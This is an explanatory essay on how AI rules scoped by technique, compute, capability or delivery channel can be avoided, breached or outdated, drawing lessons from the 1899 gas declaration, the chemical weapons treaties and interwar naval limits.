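# Rules on AI defined by technique, capability or delivery channel: how they are evaded and how to draft them

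## What a scoped rule is, and three ways it can fail

A scoped rule applies only to things that meet a stated description. A speed limit applies to one stretch of road, and a fishing quota to one species. Most laws on artificial intelligence (AI) are also scoped, because the term "AI" by itself is too imprecise to base legal duties on. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) tested the definitions then in use against six requirements for a legal definition and found them vague and far too broad. For example, many of them cover a program that plays board games, which hardly needs regulation.

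So drafters pick something narrower, such as a training method, an amount of computing, a test score or a way of selling the product. A developer can follow the wording and still do what the lawmakers meant to prevent, as happened with the 1899 ban on gas shells. Technology can also change so that the description fits the wrong systems, without anyone intending it.

### What can bring a system under a rule

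A rule's trigger is the fact that brings a system or developer under the rule. Schuett sorts triggers for AI by how a system is made, what people use it for and what it can do. Laws and bills now also use triggers based on how much went into building a system, how it reaches its users and who built it, making six kinds in all.

A method trigger names a technique. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act defined an AI system as software built with one or more listed techniques, which ranged from machine learning to statistical approaches and search methods. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021) objected that this definition counted almost all software as AI. A quantity trigger sets a threshold for some input. The Act as adopted presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic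 operations. A capability trigger would apply to any model that scores above a set mark on a test, such as one of computer hacking.

The other three kinds look away from the model itself. The AI Act has a delivery-channel trigger, since it applies to companies that place a system on the EU market or put it into service there. It also has triggers that depend on use, and treats systems for education and vocational training as high-risk. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency in frontier AI, has a trigger that depends on the type of developer: it puts duties on "large frontier developers". (A frontier model is a model among the most capable of its time; several laws define it by the computing that went into its training.)

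Drafters can join triggers with "and". Schuett gives the example of a rule for facial recognition systems that are used by law enforcement and based on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Joining triggers makes a rule more precise and spares systems that pose no risk. It also makes the rule easier to evade, because if a police force switched to another technique, the rule would no longer apply even though the force was scanning the same faces.

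Many of these triggers are proxies, measurable things used because nobody can measure the harm in advance. The amount of computing is a proxy for a model's ability, and ability is a proxy for the damage the model might do.

### How a model is built, run and released

Triggers are tied to particular stages in a model's life. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual sequence. In pre-training, developers feed a neural network billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of its internal connections, called weights, when the network makes mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

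Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. People often confuse this total with computing speed, which is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take about 53,000 of these chips a week.

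Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, for instance on a large set of radiological images. A company can fine-tune a model it didn't build, without knowing how the builder trained it. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models in this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading one. This matters for any rule triggered by the size of a training run, because a "student" model trained in a small run can acquire much of the ability of a "teacher" trained in a large one.

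Inference is running a trained model, and inference compute is the computation this takes. "Reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, use much more of it than earlier models did.

A developer can offer a model through an application programming interface (API), which keeps the weights on the developer's own machines and lets it monitor, limit or cut off use. It can publish the weights, after which anyone can download and change the model and nobody can recall it. Or it can keep the model in-house. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. They note that in-house versions often have fewer safeguards and more powers, such as permission to launch new training runs. One possible in-house use is recursive self-improvement, in which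 AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, in a repeating loop. Definitions differ, and Schuett defines it as an agent's ability to improve its own performance iteratively.

Whether a legal term for release covers in-house use is often debatable. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) argues that "placing on the market" under EU law can include a provider's use of a system in its own business, even though the phrase sounds like selling. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that many legal frameworks define "deploying" a system as using it, without requiring that the user be an outsider.

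### Avoidance, breach and drift

Suppose a country requires a safety licence for any chatbot that took more than 1,000 units of computing to train. Company A trains two models with 900 units each and puts them behind a single chat window, so its customers get roughly what a larger model would give them. Company B trains one model with 1,400 units and reports 950. Company C opens five years later, when better methods need only 300 units to achieve what used to take 1,000. It sells a powerful chatbot without a licence, never having considered the threshold.

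Company A's conduct is avoidance, because it obeys the wording of the rule but defeats its purpose. The British tax authority's *Introduction to tax avoidance* describes avoidance as operating "within the letter, but not the spirit, of the law". Some scholars call it "avoision". *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) sorts the forms avoision could take under the EU AI Act. It counts conduct as avoision only if the conduct complies with the letter of the law, runs against the law's intent and makes economic sense for the firm.

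Company B has committed a breach, which is conduct that breaks the rule's wording, whether openly or in secret. The tax equivalent is evasion, which the British government's *No Safe Havens 2019* (2019) calls "always illegal". Breach is harder to tell from avoidance in practice than the definitions suggest. The British guidance warns that most avoidance schemes do not work, so a firm that believes it has kept to the letter of a rule may later learn that it has not, and face penalties.

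Company C is a case of drift, in which a rule loses coverage because technology changes, without anyone intending to escape it. Heim and Koessler note that more efficient algorithms gradually reduce the training compute a given ability requires, and they treat this as ordinary progress, not circumvention. Drift also occurs when developers' methods for improving models change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from work done after pre-training and from extra computing at the time of use. As that continues, a rule that counts only pre-training compute misses more of what makes a model capable.

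A rule's coverage can also grow without any change to its text. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) gives the example of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1980s anti-hacking statute that at first covered government computers. Amendments widened it, and the spread of personal computers and smartphones then widened it further. The statute also punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access", and on one plausible reading, an employee who checked social media at work against company policy broke federal law. Appeals courts disagreed about this for decades, until the Supreme Court chose a narrow reading in 2021 by six votes to three.

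The three failures have different causes, so they need different remedies. Company A hides nothing, so extra inspectors would achieve little. The rule needs better wording, perhaps a clause that counts models sold together as one. Company B got away with breaking a well-worded rule because the checking was poor, and records from its chip supplier would have exposed it. Neither remedy would work for Company C. Somebody has to review the figure of 1,000 units regularly and have the legal power to change it.

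Two devices can improve a rule's wording. A general purpose criterion bans a whole class of things, whatever the method or substance, except for listed permitted purposes. A catch-all clause extends a rule to unlisted things that are similar or have the same effect. Burk (2015), in *Perverse Innovation*, finds a similar rule in patent law, where replacing one element of a patent's claims with a known substitute still infringes. He suggests a test like this for regulation, so that a firm could design around a rule only by inventing something.

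### When substitution pays

Substitution means replacing the regulated method or route with an unregulated one that gives a similar result. Whether a developer gains by it comes down to a comparison:

cost of switching + value of lost performance < cost of complying

When the left side is smaller, substitution saves the developer money. For example, a rule might require outside safety tests for every model built with method M. Using invented numbers again, complying costs €10 million over the life of the model. Rebuilding the product with method N costs €3 million, and the new product is slightly worse, which loses €4 million in sales. Switching costs €7 million in total, so the developer switches and saves €3 million.

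Now the regulator extends the rule to N. The next-best method, O, costs €5 million to adopt and loses €9 million in sales, a total of €14 million, so the developer complies. Two years later, research has improved O and cut the lost sales to €4 million. The left side falls to €9 million and substitution pays again, although the rule has not changed. A wording that closes the gap when it is adopted may therefore stop working as the alternatives improve.

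Regulators can also change the right side. If the tests had cost €6 million, the first switch to N would not have paid off, even with the rule's wording unchanged.

The same comparison helps distinguish avoidance from drift. In drift, N is so much better than M that the gain exceeds the cost of switching. The left side is then negative, and developers would move to N even in a country with no rule. In avoidance, switching has a net cost, and developers do it only because of the rule. An investigator can therefore ask whether the firm, or its rivals in unregulated countries, would have made the change anyway.

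A firm considering a breach makes a different calculation. It compares the cost of complying with the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, and up to 17% of development costs. The Act's heaviest fines run to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue. If a €35 million fine applied, breaking the law to save €400,000 would lose money on average once the chance of paying the fine rose above about 1.1%. High compliance costs and much higher fines together push a firm towards following the letter of the law while avoiding the duty it was meant to impose. This is still mostly a prediction. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that there is little documentation of such conduct under the Act so far, and they rely on precedents from other fields.

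### Four questions to ask of any trigger

According to Heim and Koessler, training compute is useful to a regulator partly because it tracks risk, is easy to measure early, is hard to circumvent, and can be verified by outsiders. These features, together with the three failures and the inequality, give four questions that apply to any trigger.

A scoped rule can fail by matching the harm poorly, so that it covers harmless systems and misses harmful ones. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2025) points out that a threshold on computing could include harmless climate models and miss misinformation bots that need little computing.

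A scoped rule can fail if it depends on something no one can measure in time. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but can't get a test score until there is a model to test, or count users until after release, when the harm may have already begun.

The left side of the inequality is how hard it is for a developer to replace the trigger. Wang and colleagues describe one that was easily replaced. EU legislation on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA technology, so seed producers turned to radiation and chemicals that cause random mutations. The resulting crops had similar commercial traits and possibly comparable or greater risks. Training compute looks much harder to replace because, as Heim and Koessler argued in 2024, cutting it generally makes a model less capable. Distillation and heavier use of inference compute have since weakened that argument.

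When the developer alone controls the measurement, a regulator may never learn of a breach, however well the drafters chose the trigger. Kwon and Casper observe that under the EU rules for the riskiest general-purpose models, the provider itself decides whether a change to a model is "material" enough to require a new assessment. SB 53 has no independent verification mechanism.

The four questions seldom all have good answers. Scores on capability tests track harm better than training compute does, but they arrive later and are harder to produce. Heim and Koessler would therefore use compute only as a first filter, to decide which models to examine more closely.

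### Whether precise wording is worth having

Legal scholars have long argued over how precise the law should be, and AI has revived the debate. Some think rules tied to a technology will always invite gaming. Wang and colleagues argue that a technical description captures technology at one moment and gives companies a reason to design systems that fall just outside it. They think lawmakers should normally regulate uses and consequences. Dickinson goes further and would leave new technology mostly to the general law of fraud, injury and contract. He argues that agencies revise their rules so slowly that a rule can be outdated by the time it takes effect. General principles such as "reasonable care" leave the details to a judge who has the facts.

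The other camp replies that people can follow, and courts can enforce, only rules they can understand beforehand. The US Supreme Court held in 1926 that a statute fails if people of ordinary intelligence "must necessarily guess at its meaning", and EU law has a similar principle of legal certainty. Dickinson himself grants that most drivers prefer a posted speed limit to a ban on "unreasonable" speed. He also writes in an earlier article, *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024), that car manufacturers have historically favoured precise requirements for airbags or shoulder restraints over a duty to make cars "reasonably safe". Broad wording can fail too, as the decades of doubt over the hacking statute show. It does not reliably outlast changes in technology either. The US Congress tried to write the Copyright Act of 1976 in technology-neutral terms, but home video recorders and streaming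 still produced disputes that it had not foreseen.

The first camp overstates its case by saying "always". By the inequality, a precise trigger holds as long as avoiding it costs more than complying, and that varies from trigger to trigger. The appeal to judges also has little force where the harm is irreversible, because judges assess reasonable care only after the accident. Wang and colleagues accept this, with nuclear safety as their model. They would allow technical triggers where neutral rules are impractical, where the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and where the benefits outweigh the damage. The second camp has no good answer to the seed producers, because a court could have enforced the wording on recombinant DNA perfectly without affecting the mutated crops.

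Precise requirements can be set outside the statute. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes a hierarchy in which legislation stays fairly abstract, regulations add detail and voluntary technical standards add more. In the EU, a firm that meets a standard from an appointed body is presumed to comply with the law. Firms then know how to comply, and a standards body can change the detail without new legislation. But a firm can still game a standard, like any other precise text, unless someone is prepared to enforce the broader duty above it.

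## The 1899 ban on gas shells and the wording that replaced it

Twenty-six states met at The Hague in 1899 for a peace conference. They agreed no limits on armies or armaments, but they wrote down the customs of war on land and adopted declarations against explosives launched from balloons, shells that spread gas, and bullets that expand in the body. The gas declaration was defined by delivery channel, so it covered gas only when shells spread it. It failed in 1915, and diplomats spent the rest of the century rewriting it.

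### Two limits in one sentence

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) publishes the text as *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*. Its parties promised not to use "projectiles the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". The word "projectiles" limits the ban to gas delivered in something fired or thrown. "Sole object" limits it by purpose, so a shell that spreads gas and also does other damage falls outside it. The declaration bound its parties only in wars among themselves, and stopped binding them if a non-party joined either side.

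The drafters probably named "projectiles" because shells were the form of gas weapon they found easiest to imagine. Frederick Holls, a member of the US delegation, reports in *The Peace Conference at the Hague* (1900) that the proposal came before a naval sub-committee that was also dealing with the calibre of guns and the thickness of armour, so shells were already part of its work. Nobody had a working gas weapon to describe, and Captain Alfred Mahan, the American naval delegate, objected that the members were therefore voting in ignorance. He added that it made little sense to be tender about gassing men when a navy could lawfully sink a ship at midnight and drown four or five hundred.

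The usual explanation of "sole object" is technical. Ordinary explosives give off poisonous fumes when they burst, so a ban on every shell that spreads harmful gas would have banned most artillery. But "sole" was stricter than the job required. "Main object" would have spared the ordinary shell too, without sparing a gas shell that had a few metal balls inside. ("Solely" causes similar trouble in AI statutes.)

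Russia proposed wider wording that would have prohibited new means of destruction based on electricity or chemistry, on the ground that existing weapons were destructive enough. After a short discussion, the delegates set the proposal aside for further study. Holls remarks that no great power except Russia would accept limits on military improvements that increased efficiency. Agreement on any text therefore depended partly on keeping it narrow, and even so the United States refused to sign. Britain had made its vote conditional on unanimity and did not join until 1907.

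### The argument over bullets

Delegates at the same conference debated whether to name details or state a principle. The draft on bullets prohibited those that expand or flatten easily, such as bullets whose hard jacket leaves part of the core exposed. Captain William Crozier of the US Army warned that there was "always danger in attempting to cover a principle by the specification of details", and described two ways a designer could evade the draft. He could make the jacket complete but so thin in places that it had no effect, or shape the point so that the bullet tumbled inside the body. Either design would comply with the text, and either might wound more cruelly than the bullets it replaced.

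Crozier wanted to ban any bullet that did more harm than was necessary to put a man out of action. His opponents called this too vague, and the conference never voted on it. Their objection had some merit, although Holls was sure that history would side with Crozier, his colleague. Britain was defending its Dum Dum bullet, which left a little of the core uncovered, and insisted that it caused no useless suffering. By Crozier's own account, his wording would have banned the Dum Dum only if somebody made out a case against it. Under the text that the conference adopted, an officer could check a bullet by looking at its jacket.

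### From mixed shells to the cylinders at Ypres

In October 1914, near Neuve-Chapelle in northern France, German guns fired about 3,000 shells that held shrapnel balls packed in an irritant powder. The French troops hardly noticed the irritant. Because the shells also wounded with shrapnel, Germany could argue that spreading gas was not their sole object.

On 22 April 1915, outside Ypres in Belgium, German soldiers opened the valves of nearly 6,000 steel cylinders and let the wind carry roughly 150 tonnes of chlorine over the Allied trenches. The course *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons*, from Nonproliferation eLearning, describes the attack as a circumvention of the 1899 ban because the gas was neither fired from a gun nor thrown.

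German officials and lawyers relied on that wording. They argued that a cylinder was not a projectile and that the earlier shells had more than one object. They also argued that France had used gas first, since French troops had fired tear-gas cartridges in 1914, and that gas was no crueller than high explosive. Lord Kitchener, the British war minister, accused Germany in the House of Lords of breaking a declaration it had signed. In a newspaper report of his speech, the text he read out omits the word "sole" but includes "projectiles", the word that gave Germany its best defence against his accusation.

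A better reply was to cite another document from the same conference, the regulations on land warfare, which Germany had accepted. They banned poison and poisoned weapons however an army delivered them, and chlorine harms by its toxic action on the lungs. Germany answered that "poison" meant poisoned wells, food and blades, and that the states would not have needed a separate declaration on gas if the word had covered it.

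The history gives this answer some support. Zanders (2025) found in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* that the delegates passed the article on poison without discussion but argued at length over gas. They thought of poison as a natural substance from a murky past and of asphyxiating gas as a product of modern chemistry. In his account, the old customary ban on poison gradually stopped covering the new chemicals. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI nevertheless concluded in *CBW and the Law of War* (1973) that chemical weapons will in many cases fall under the general ban on poison.

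SIPRI's reading is sounder, because forbidding one kind of gas weapon does not permit all the others. But the German argument shows how adding a specific rule can weaken a general one, because lawyers can cite the addition as proof that the general rule did not already cover such cases. A clause stating that the declaration did not affect the ban on poison would have answered that argument.

### Whether better wording would have kept gas out of the war

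The later fighting doesn't fit well with the drafting lesson people often draw from this story, that the word "projectiles" let gas into the war. If the wording had been what held armies back, they would have kept to cylinders and mixed shells. But in 1916 French and German gunners were already firing shells with lethal gas as their main filling, which the declaration plainly forbade. Armies that had begun by avoiding the ban were now breaching it, though each side called its own conduct retaliation. From April 1917 they did not even need that excuse, because the declaration lapsed by its own terms when the United States, which had never joined it, entered the war. By 1918, according to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, high commands had left the decision to fire gas shells to commanders in the field.

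Germany might have chosen cylinders even without the rule, so their use may not have been purely an attempt to avoid it. Fritz Haber, the chemist who directed the Ypres attack, had military reasons to prefer cylinders, because Germany was short of shells and its guns could not put enough gas in one place at one time to form a dense cloud. The rule left open a method the army already wanted to use, so Germany gave up almost nothing by using it.

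Still, the declaration's wording probably made the first attack easier. It let Germany present the attack as lawful and gave neutral governments a reason to hesitate before condemning it. Better wording would have made the attack a clear breach, but that would have mattered much less to a general who hoped gas would end the deadlock in the trenches than to a court or a neutral power. The declaration provided for no inspections or penalties.

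The Final Act of the conference, also published by the ICRC, describes the balloon declaration as a ban on launching projectiles and explosives from balloons "or by other similar new methods". Those last words covered aeroplanes four years before the Wright brothers flew one. The declaration's scope was far better than that of the gas declaration, but it lasted only five years. Holls reports that a sub-committee had voted for a permanent ban, and that Crozier persuaded the full committee to make it temporary. Bombs dropped from balloons in 1899 could not be aimed, so they would fall on people who had nothing to do with the fighting. Crozier thought later inventions might remove this objection, and he wanted states to be free to reconsider the ban.

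His reasoning was sensible, but an expiry date puts the burden on whoever wants to keep a rule, and the rule may lapse just as the weapon becomes worth having. A second conference renewed the ban in 1907, but Germany, France and Russia did not join, and German airships were bombing British towns by January 1915. States had accepted broad wording when they knew it would soon lapse, and several refused it once aircraft began to look useful.

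### From the Geneva Protocol to a definition by purpose

After the war the victors forbade Germany to make or import chemical weapons. In 1921 and 1922 five naval powers met in Washington and considered a rule that would bind all countries. Their experts reported that no one could supervise research or restrict the manufacture of gases that peacetime industry needed in growing amounts. They recommended banning gas attacks on cities but not limiting the use of gas against soldiers. According to The Trench, Elihu Root, a former US secretary of state, overrode the experts by proposing language from the peace treaty with Germany, which condemned "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases, and all analogous liquids, materials or devices". The Washington treaty never took effect because France, which disliked its clauses on submarines, refused to ratify it.

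In 1925 a conference on the arms trade in Geneva tried to stop the export of chemical weapons. The delegates could find no way to tell these weapons from ordinary goods, because the compounds were the same. Countries without a chemical industry also protested that a trade ban would leave them helpless against countries that had one. The delegates settled for a one-page protocol banning use in war, which reused the Washington wording and added bacteriological warfare at Poland's insistence.

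Neither of the 1899 limits appears in the Geneva Protocol. It names both "asphyxiating" and "poisonous" gases, so a lawyer can no longer evade the ban by arguing that a gas is one rather than the other. The words "other" and "analogous" act as a catch-all. Zanders points out that states could still develop, make and store the weapons, and that the protocol bound them only towards one another. Colonial peoples and insurgents therefore had no protection under it. Many states also reserved the right to reply in kind. The scope of the catch-all was unclear too. The French text, which has equal authority, uses *similaires* where the English has "other", and governments argued for decades about whether tear gas was similar enough to be covered.

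In May 1932 a committee of 14 states, working for the League of Nations' disarmament conference, took up the problem that the experts in Washington had failed to solve. The League of Nations' *Report to the General Commission* (1932) observes that chemicals become weapons only through the way people use them, so the committee based its definition on use. It proposed to prohibit the use, "for the purpose of injuring an adversary", of any harmful substance, natural or synthetic, solid, liquid or gas, "whatever the method of their use". This covered snake venom as well as chlorine. The committee refused to draw up a list because the definition had to cover substances that nobody had yet discovered.

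The committee also solved the problem that "sole object" was meant to address, which was that ordinary explosives give off fumes. It exempted those fumes unless someone had designed or used the explosives to produce them. A shell like the one from Neuve-Chapelle would not have been exempt, since its irritant was added deliberately. The committee also exempted smoke screens, as long as the smoke was harmless in normal use. It declined to exempt milder gases because ranking gases by harm would have been slow and needed constant revision, and because a soldier under attack could easily mistake a permitted gas for a forbidden one.

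The 1932 committee still relied on one guess about technology. It covered plants in its section on germ warfare but made no special mention of them when dealing with chemicals, because its members thought that any chemical able to damage crops in war would also harm people or animals, or make the crops harmful to them. Thirty years later, American aircraft were spraying herbicides over Vietnam, and the US government maintained that the law on gas did not cover herbicides. SIPRI, writing just after the main spraying campaign, treated the use of chemicals against plants as the most important doubtful case in the law.

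The Trench (2015) traces the general purpose criterion to that report. The disarmament conference put the criterion into a draft treaty but collapsed in 1934 without adopting it. The Soviet delegation had already complained that the committee was only restating the Geneva Protocol in more detail. The delegation wanted a ban on peacetime preparations for chemical warfare, which it thought mattered far more than a ban on use.

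### How the 1993 treaty joins a purpose to three lists

States first applied the criterion to preparations in the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature on 10 April 1972. Its parties may not make or keep biological agents or toxins in types and quantities that "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The convention did not list specific germs or set up an inspectorate.

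The Chemical Weapons Convention, opened for signature in 1993 and in force since 1997, has both lists and inspectors. It treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and the types and quantities must also fit the purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that don't depend on toxicity, such as rocket fuel; and law enforcement, including riot control. A toxic chemical is one whose chemical action on life processes can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The definition again omits plants, and herbicides appear only in the preamble.

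An inspector cannot tell from a definition like this which factory to visit. The treaty therefore adds three lists, called schedules, which determine what states must declare and what the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) may routinely inspect.

| Group | Examples | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, sulphur mustard | A state may hold at most one tonne in total, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes |
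| Schedule 2: some commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and for making mustard gas | States declare plants above set quantities; inspectors visit the larger ones |
| Schedule 3: large-scale commercial use | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | States declare plants that make over 30 tonnes a year; inspections can start above 200 tonnes |
| On no schedule | Chlorine | No schedule-based declaration, but the ban on weapons still applies |

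The last row shows how the parts work together. Chlorine, the gas used at Ypres, is on no schedule because water works and plastics factories use so much of it that listing it would create too much paperwork for inspectors. Using it as a weapon is still illegal. In 2020, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian military helicopter had dropped a chlorine cylinder on a hospital in 2017. Syria could not have argued in its defense that chlorine was unlisted or that a cylinder was not a shell.

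The system has worked well where states have declared their stockpiles. According to Nonproliferation eLearning, eight countries declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical agents, and in July 2023 the OPCW certified that all of it had been destroyed.

### Novichok: banned before it was listed

Soviet chemists developed the Novichok nerve agents in secret during the 1970s and 1980s. Vil Mirzayanov, who had worked in the programme, revealed its existence in 1992, as diplomats were finishing the chemical treaty. None of the agents went onto the treaty's schedules. Governments seem to have been reluctant even to discuss them, partly because a published entry reveals something about how to make the substance.

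In March 2018 an attacker put a Novichok agent on the front door of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer living in Salisbury, England. He and his daughter survived. Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, died that July after her partner found a discarded perfume bottle containing the agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied the accusation. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the chemical used on the Skripals.

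The attack was illegal despite the missing entry, because a toxic chemical made for murder has no permitted purpose and is a chemical weapon from the day it is made. The missing entry did affect inspection, because a laboratory producing Novichok agents had none of the duties that apply to one producing sarin. It did not have to declare the work under Schedule 1 or count the product towards the one-tonne limit.

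In November 2019 the treaty's members made their first change to its schedules, adding Novichok agents to Schedule 1, mostly as chemical families. The change took effect in June 2020. That August a nerve agent nearly killed Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader. The OPCW reported that the substance resembled the newly listed Novichoks but was not itself on the list. The treaty's ban by purpose also covered this agent, whether it was designed to evade the list or was one of the variants the chemists had always had.

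### The difficulty of proving a purpose

Under a purpose-based ban, somebody has to show what a substance is for. The reference to "types and quantities" helps with large stockpiles, because no research programme needs a hundred tonnes of sarin. It helps much less with Novichok, where a few milligrams can kill. To test gas masks, a defence laboratory might keep about the amount needed for several murders, and protection is a permitted purpose. Britain built its case on police work and intelligence, not on routine inspection. Any catch-all clause for AI based on purpose would need a similar source of evidence.

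A permitted purpose can also hide a forbidden one. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that passed for a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. Vaccine work and weapons work both need fermenters, dangerous strains and sealed laboratories. The convention had no inspectors, and the cover lasted until defectors described the programme around 1990.

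Governments can also stretch an exception openly. In 1932 one delegation asked the League's committee to accept that police could use tear gas, and the committee agreed. The 1993 treaty kept an exception for law enforcement but did not list the chemicals police may use. In October 2002 Russian forces pumped an opioid gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding some 800 hostages. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Russia regarded this as law enforcement. The treaty's members took until 2021 to decide, over Russian opposition, that using such drugs in aerosol form does not count as law enforcement.

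## Limits on warships, missiles and nuclear tests: what counting rules missed

Most of the large arms treaties of the twentieth century limited things that a state could count or weigh, such as the tonnage of warships or the number of missile launchers, rather than defining weapons by their purpose. This avoided arguments over what a weapon was for. It also let designers see exactly where the limit stopped, and governments repeatedly spent their money on whatever the treaty left uncounted.

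### The 10,000-ton cruiser

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington to stop a battleship race that none of them wanted to pay for. Its text, in ibiblio's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited each new capital ship (a battleship or battlecruiser) to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. It also limited each navy's total capital-ship tonnage to 525,000 tons for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Aircraft carriers had separate limits. Any other warship could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, and a navy could build any number of them.

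Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on warship history, traces those last two figures to the British Hawkins-class cruisers. Most cruisers then in service were much smaller, but the limit set to fit the biggest ones became a target, and all five navies were soon building cruisers of about 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary*, cites two naval historians. Stephen Roskill concluded that the conference had ensured bigger and better-armed ships in one important class, and Sadao Asada found that the Japanese navy intended its heavy cruisers as substitutes for battleships.

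Every cruiser that kept within the limits was lawful. Without the treaty, the navies would still have built cruisers, but probably fewer of this size, so the growth counts as mild, open avoidance. The preamble gives the treaty's purpose as reducing "the burdens of competition in armament", but part of that burden had moved to cruisers.

The treaty measured ships by "standard displacement", the weight of the ship with its crew, ammunition and stores aboard, "but without fuel or reserve feed water" (the spare water for its boilers). Leaving out fuel suited the United States and Britain, whose ships had to cross oceans and would otherwise have given up guns or armour for range. The American cruiser *Pensacola* weighed 9,100 tons by this measure and about 11,500 fully loaded. The definition gave five navies with different customs a common measure, but none of them could weigh a rival's ship,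 so they had to rely on the tonnage and main dimensions that its owner reported.

Another definition left out small aircraft carriers. To stop anyone from building a battleship with a flight deck and calling it a carrier, the drafters restricted the guns a carrier could have, but they defined a carrier as a ship of more than 10,000 tons. In 1929 Japan laid down the *Ryūjō*, a carrier planned at about 8,000 tons, which would not have counted against Japan's carrier allowance. Japan accepted a cramped ship to get this exemption, then lost the exemption while the ship was still under construction, when the next treaty redefined a carrier as a ship built to carry aircraft "whatever its displacement".

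### Japan's Mogami class

That next treaty came from a conference in London in 1930, and it limited the cruisers of the United States, Britain and Japan. Its text, in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, divides cruisers by the calibre (barrel width) of their guns. The United States could have 18 cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches, Britain 15 and Japan 12. Cruisers with smaller guns had a cap on total tonnage but not on number, and each could still weigh 10,000 tons.

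Japan had already built or begun building its 12 heavy cruisers, so it designed the Mogami class, four large ships that each carried fifteen 6.1-inch guns and so counted as light cruisers under the treaty. The designers planned for the navy to replace the turrets later with 8-inch ones. Japan gave notice in December 1934 that it was leaving the Washington treaty, and both treaties' limits lapsed at the end of 1936. According to NavWeaps's history of the gun, the navy replaced the Mogamis' guns in 1939 and 1940 and reused some of them on the battleship *Yamato*. Each ship then had ten 8-inch guns, and the weight of shell it could fire at once rose from about 840 kg to 1,260 kg.

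Japan avoided the gun limits legally, since the ships always carried what the law then allowed, but it breached the tonnage limit. It declared 8,500 tons for each ship, although the true design figure was about 9,500. The *Mogami* weighed 11,169 tons on its trials, but that figure includes some fuel and so overstates the gap. When the Royal Navy's head of ship construction was told of the declared weight in 1935, he reportedly answered that the Japanese must be building their ships out of cardboard or lying. Japan had understated the weight, but its designers had also saved so much weight that welds in the hull cracked during gunnery trials, and the ships needed rebuilding.

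The drafters could have based the gun rule on wording they used elsewhere in the same treaty. Warships of between 600 and 2,000 tons were exempt from the limits only if, among other conditions, they were not "designed or fitted to launch torpedoes". The treaty classified cruisers only by the guns they carried. If it had classified ships designed to take a larger gun as heavy cruisers, the Mogamis would have been heavy cruisers from the start. But that rule would have been harder to enforce, because a foreign naval attaché can see a gun barrel from the quay but not the plans for its replacement.

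The United States and Britain responded by building large light cruisers too. According to the IET, a British engineering institution, all three navies were trying to get round the limits on heavy cruisers. In 1936 another London treaty capped new light cruisers at 8,000 tons, which would have closed the loophole, but Japan did not sign it.

Japan also used the exemption for warships of 600 tons or less. It put three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes, nearly a destroyer's armament, on torpedo boats with a nominal weight of 535 tons. Designing a ship around a threshold can endanger its crew. One of these boats, the *Tomozuru*, capsized in a storm in March 1934, killing about 100 of its crew.

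### Germany's false tonnage

Germany was not at the Washington conference because, according to the U.S. Navy's history of the period, the organisers believed the Treaty of Versailles had already dealt with German disarmament. That treaty let Germany replace its old battleships only with armoured ships of up to 10,000 tons, which the Allies expected to be suited to coastal defence.

From 1929 Germany laid down three ships of the Deutschland class, which the press called pocket battleships. Each had six 11-inch guns and diesel engines that gave it a very long range. They were designed so that few ships would be both fast enough to catch them and powerful enough to sink them. These features were a clever use of the permitted tonnage, but the ships exceeded it. The government announced 10,000 tons for each, while the real standard displacements were about 10,600, 11,550 and 12,340. Germany broke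 the limit and concealed the breach with a false figure, so redrafting the limit would not have prevented it.

Allied inspectors had left Germany two years before work on the first ship began. But the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Disarmament in Perspective* (1968) compared agreements made between the world wars and found little relation between how much inspection a treaty had and how well states obeyed it. None of the naval treaties set up a control body. Compliance seemed to depend more on whether a state had negotiated the terms or had them imposed on it, whether those terms respected its security, and its sense of honour.

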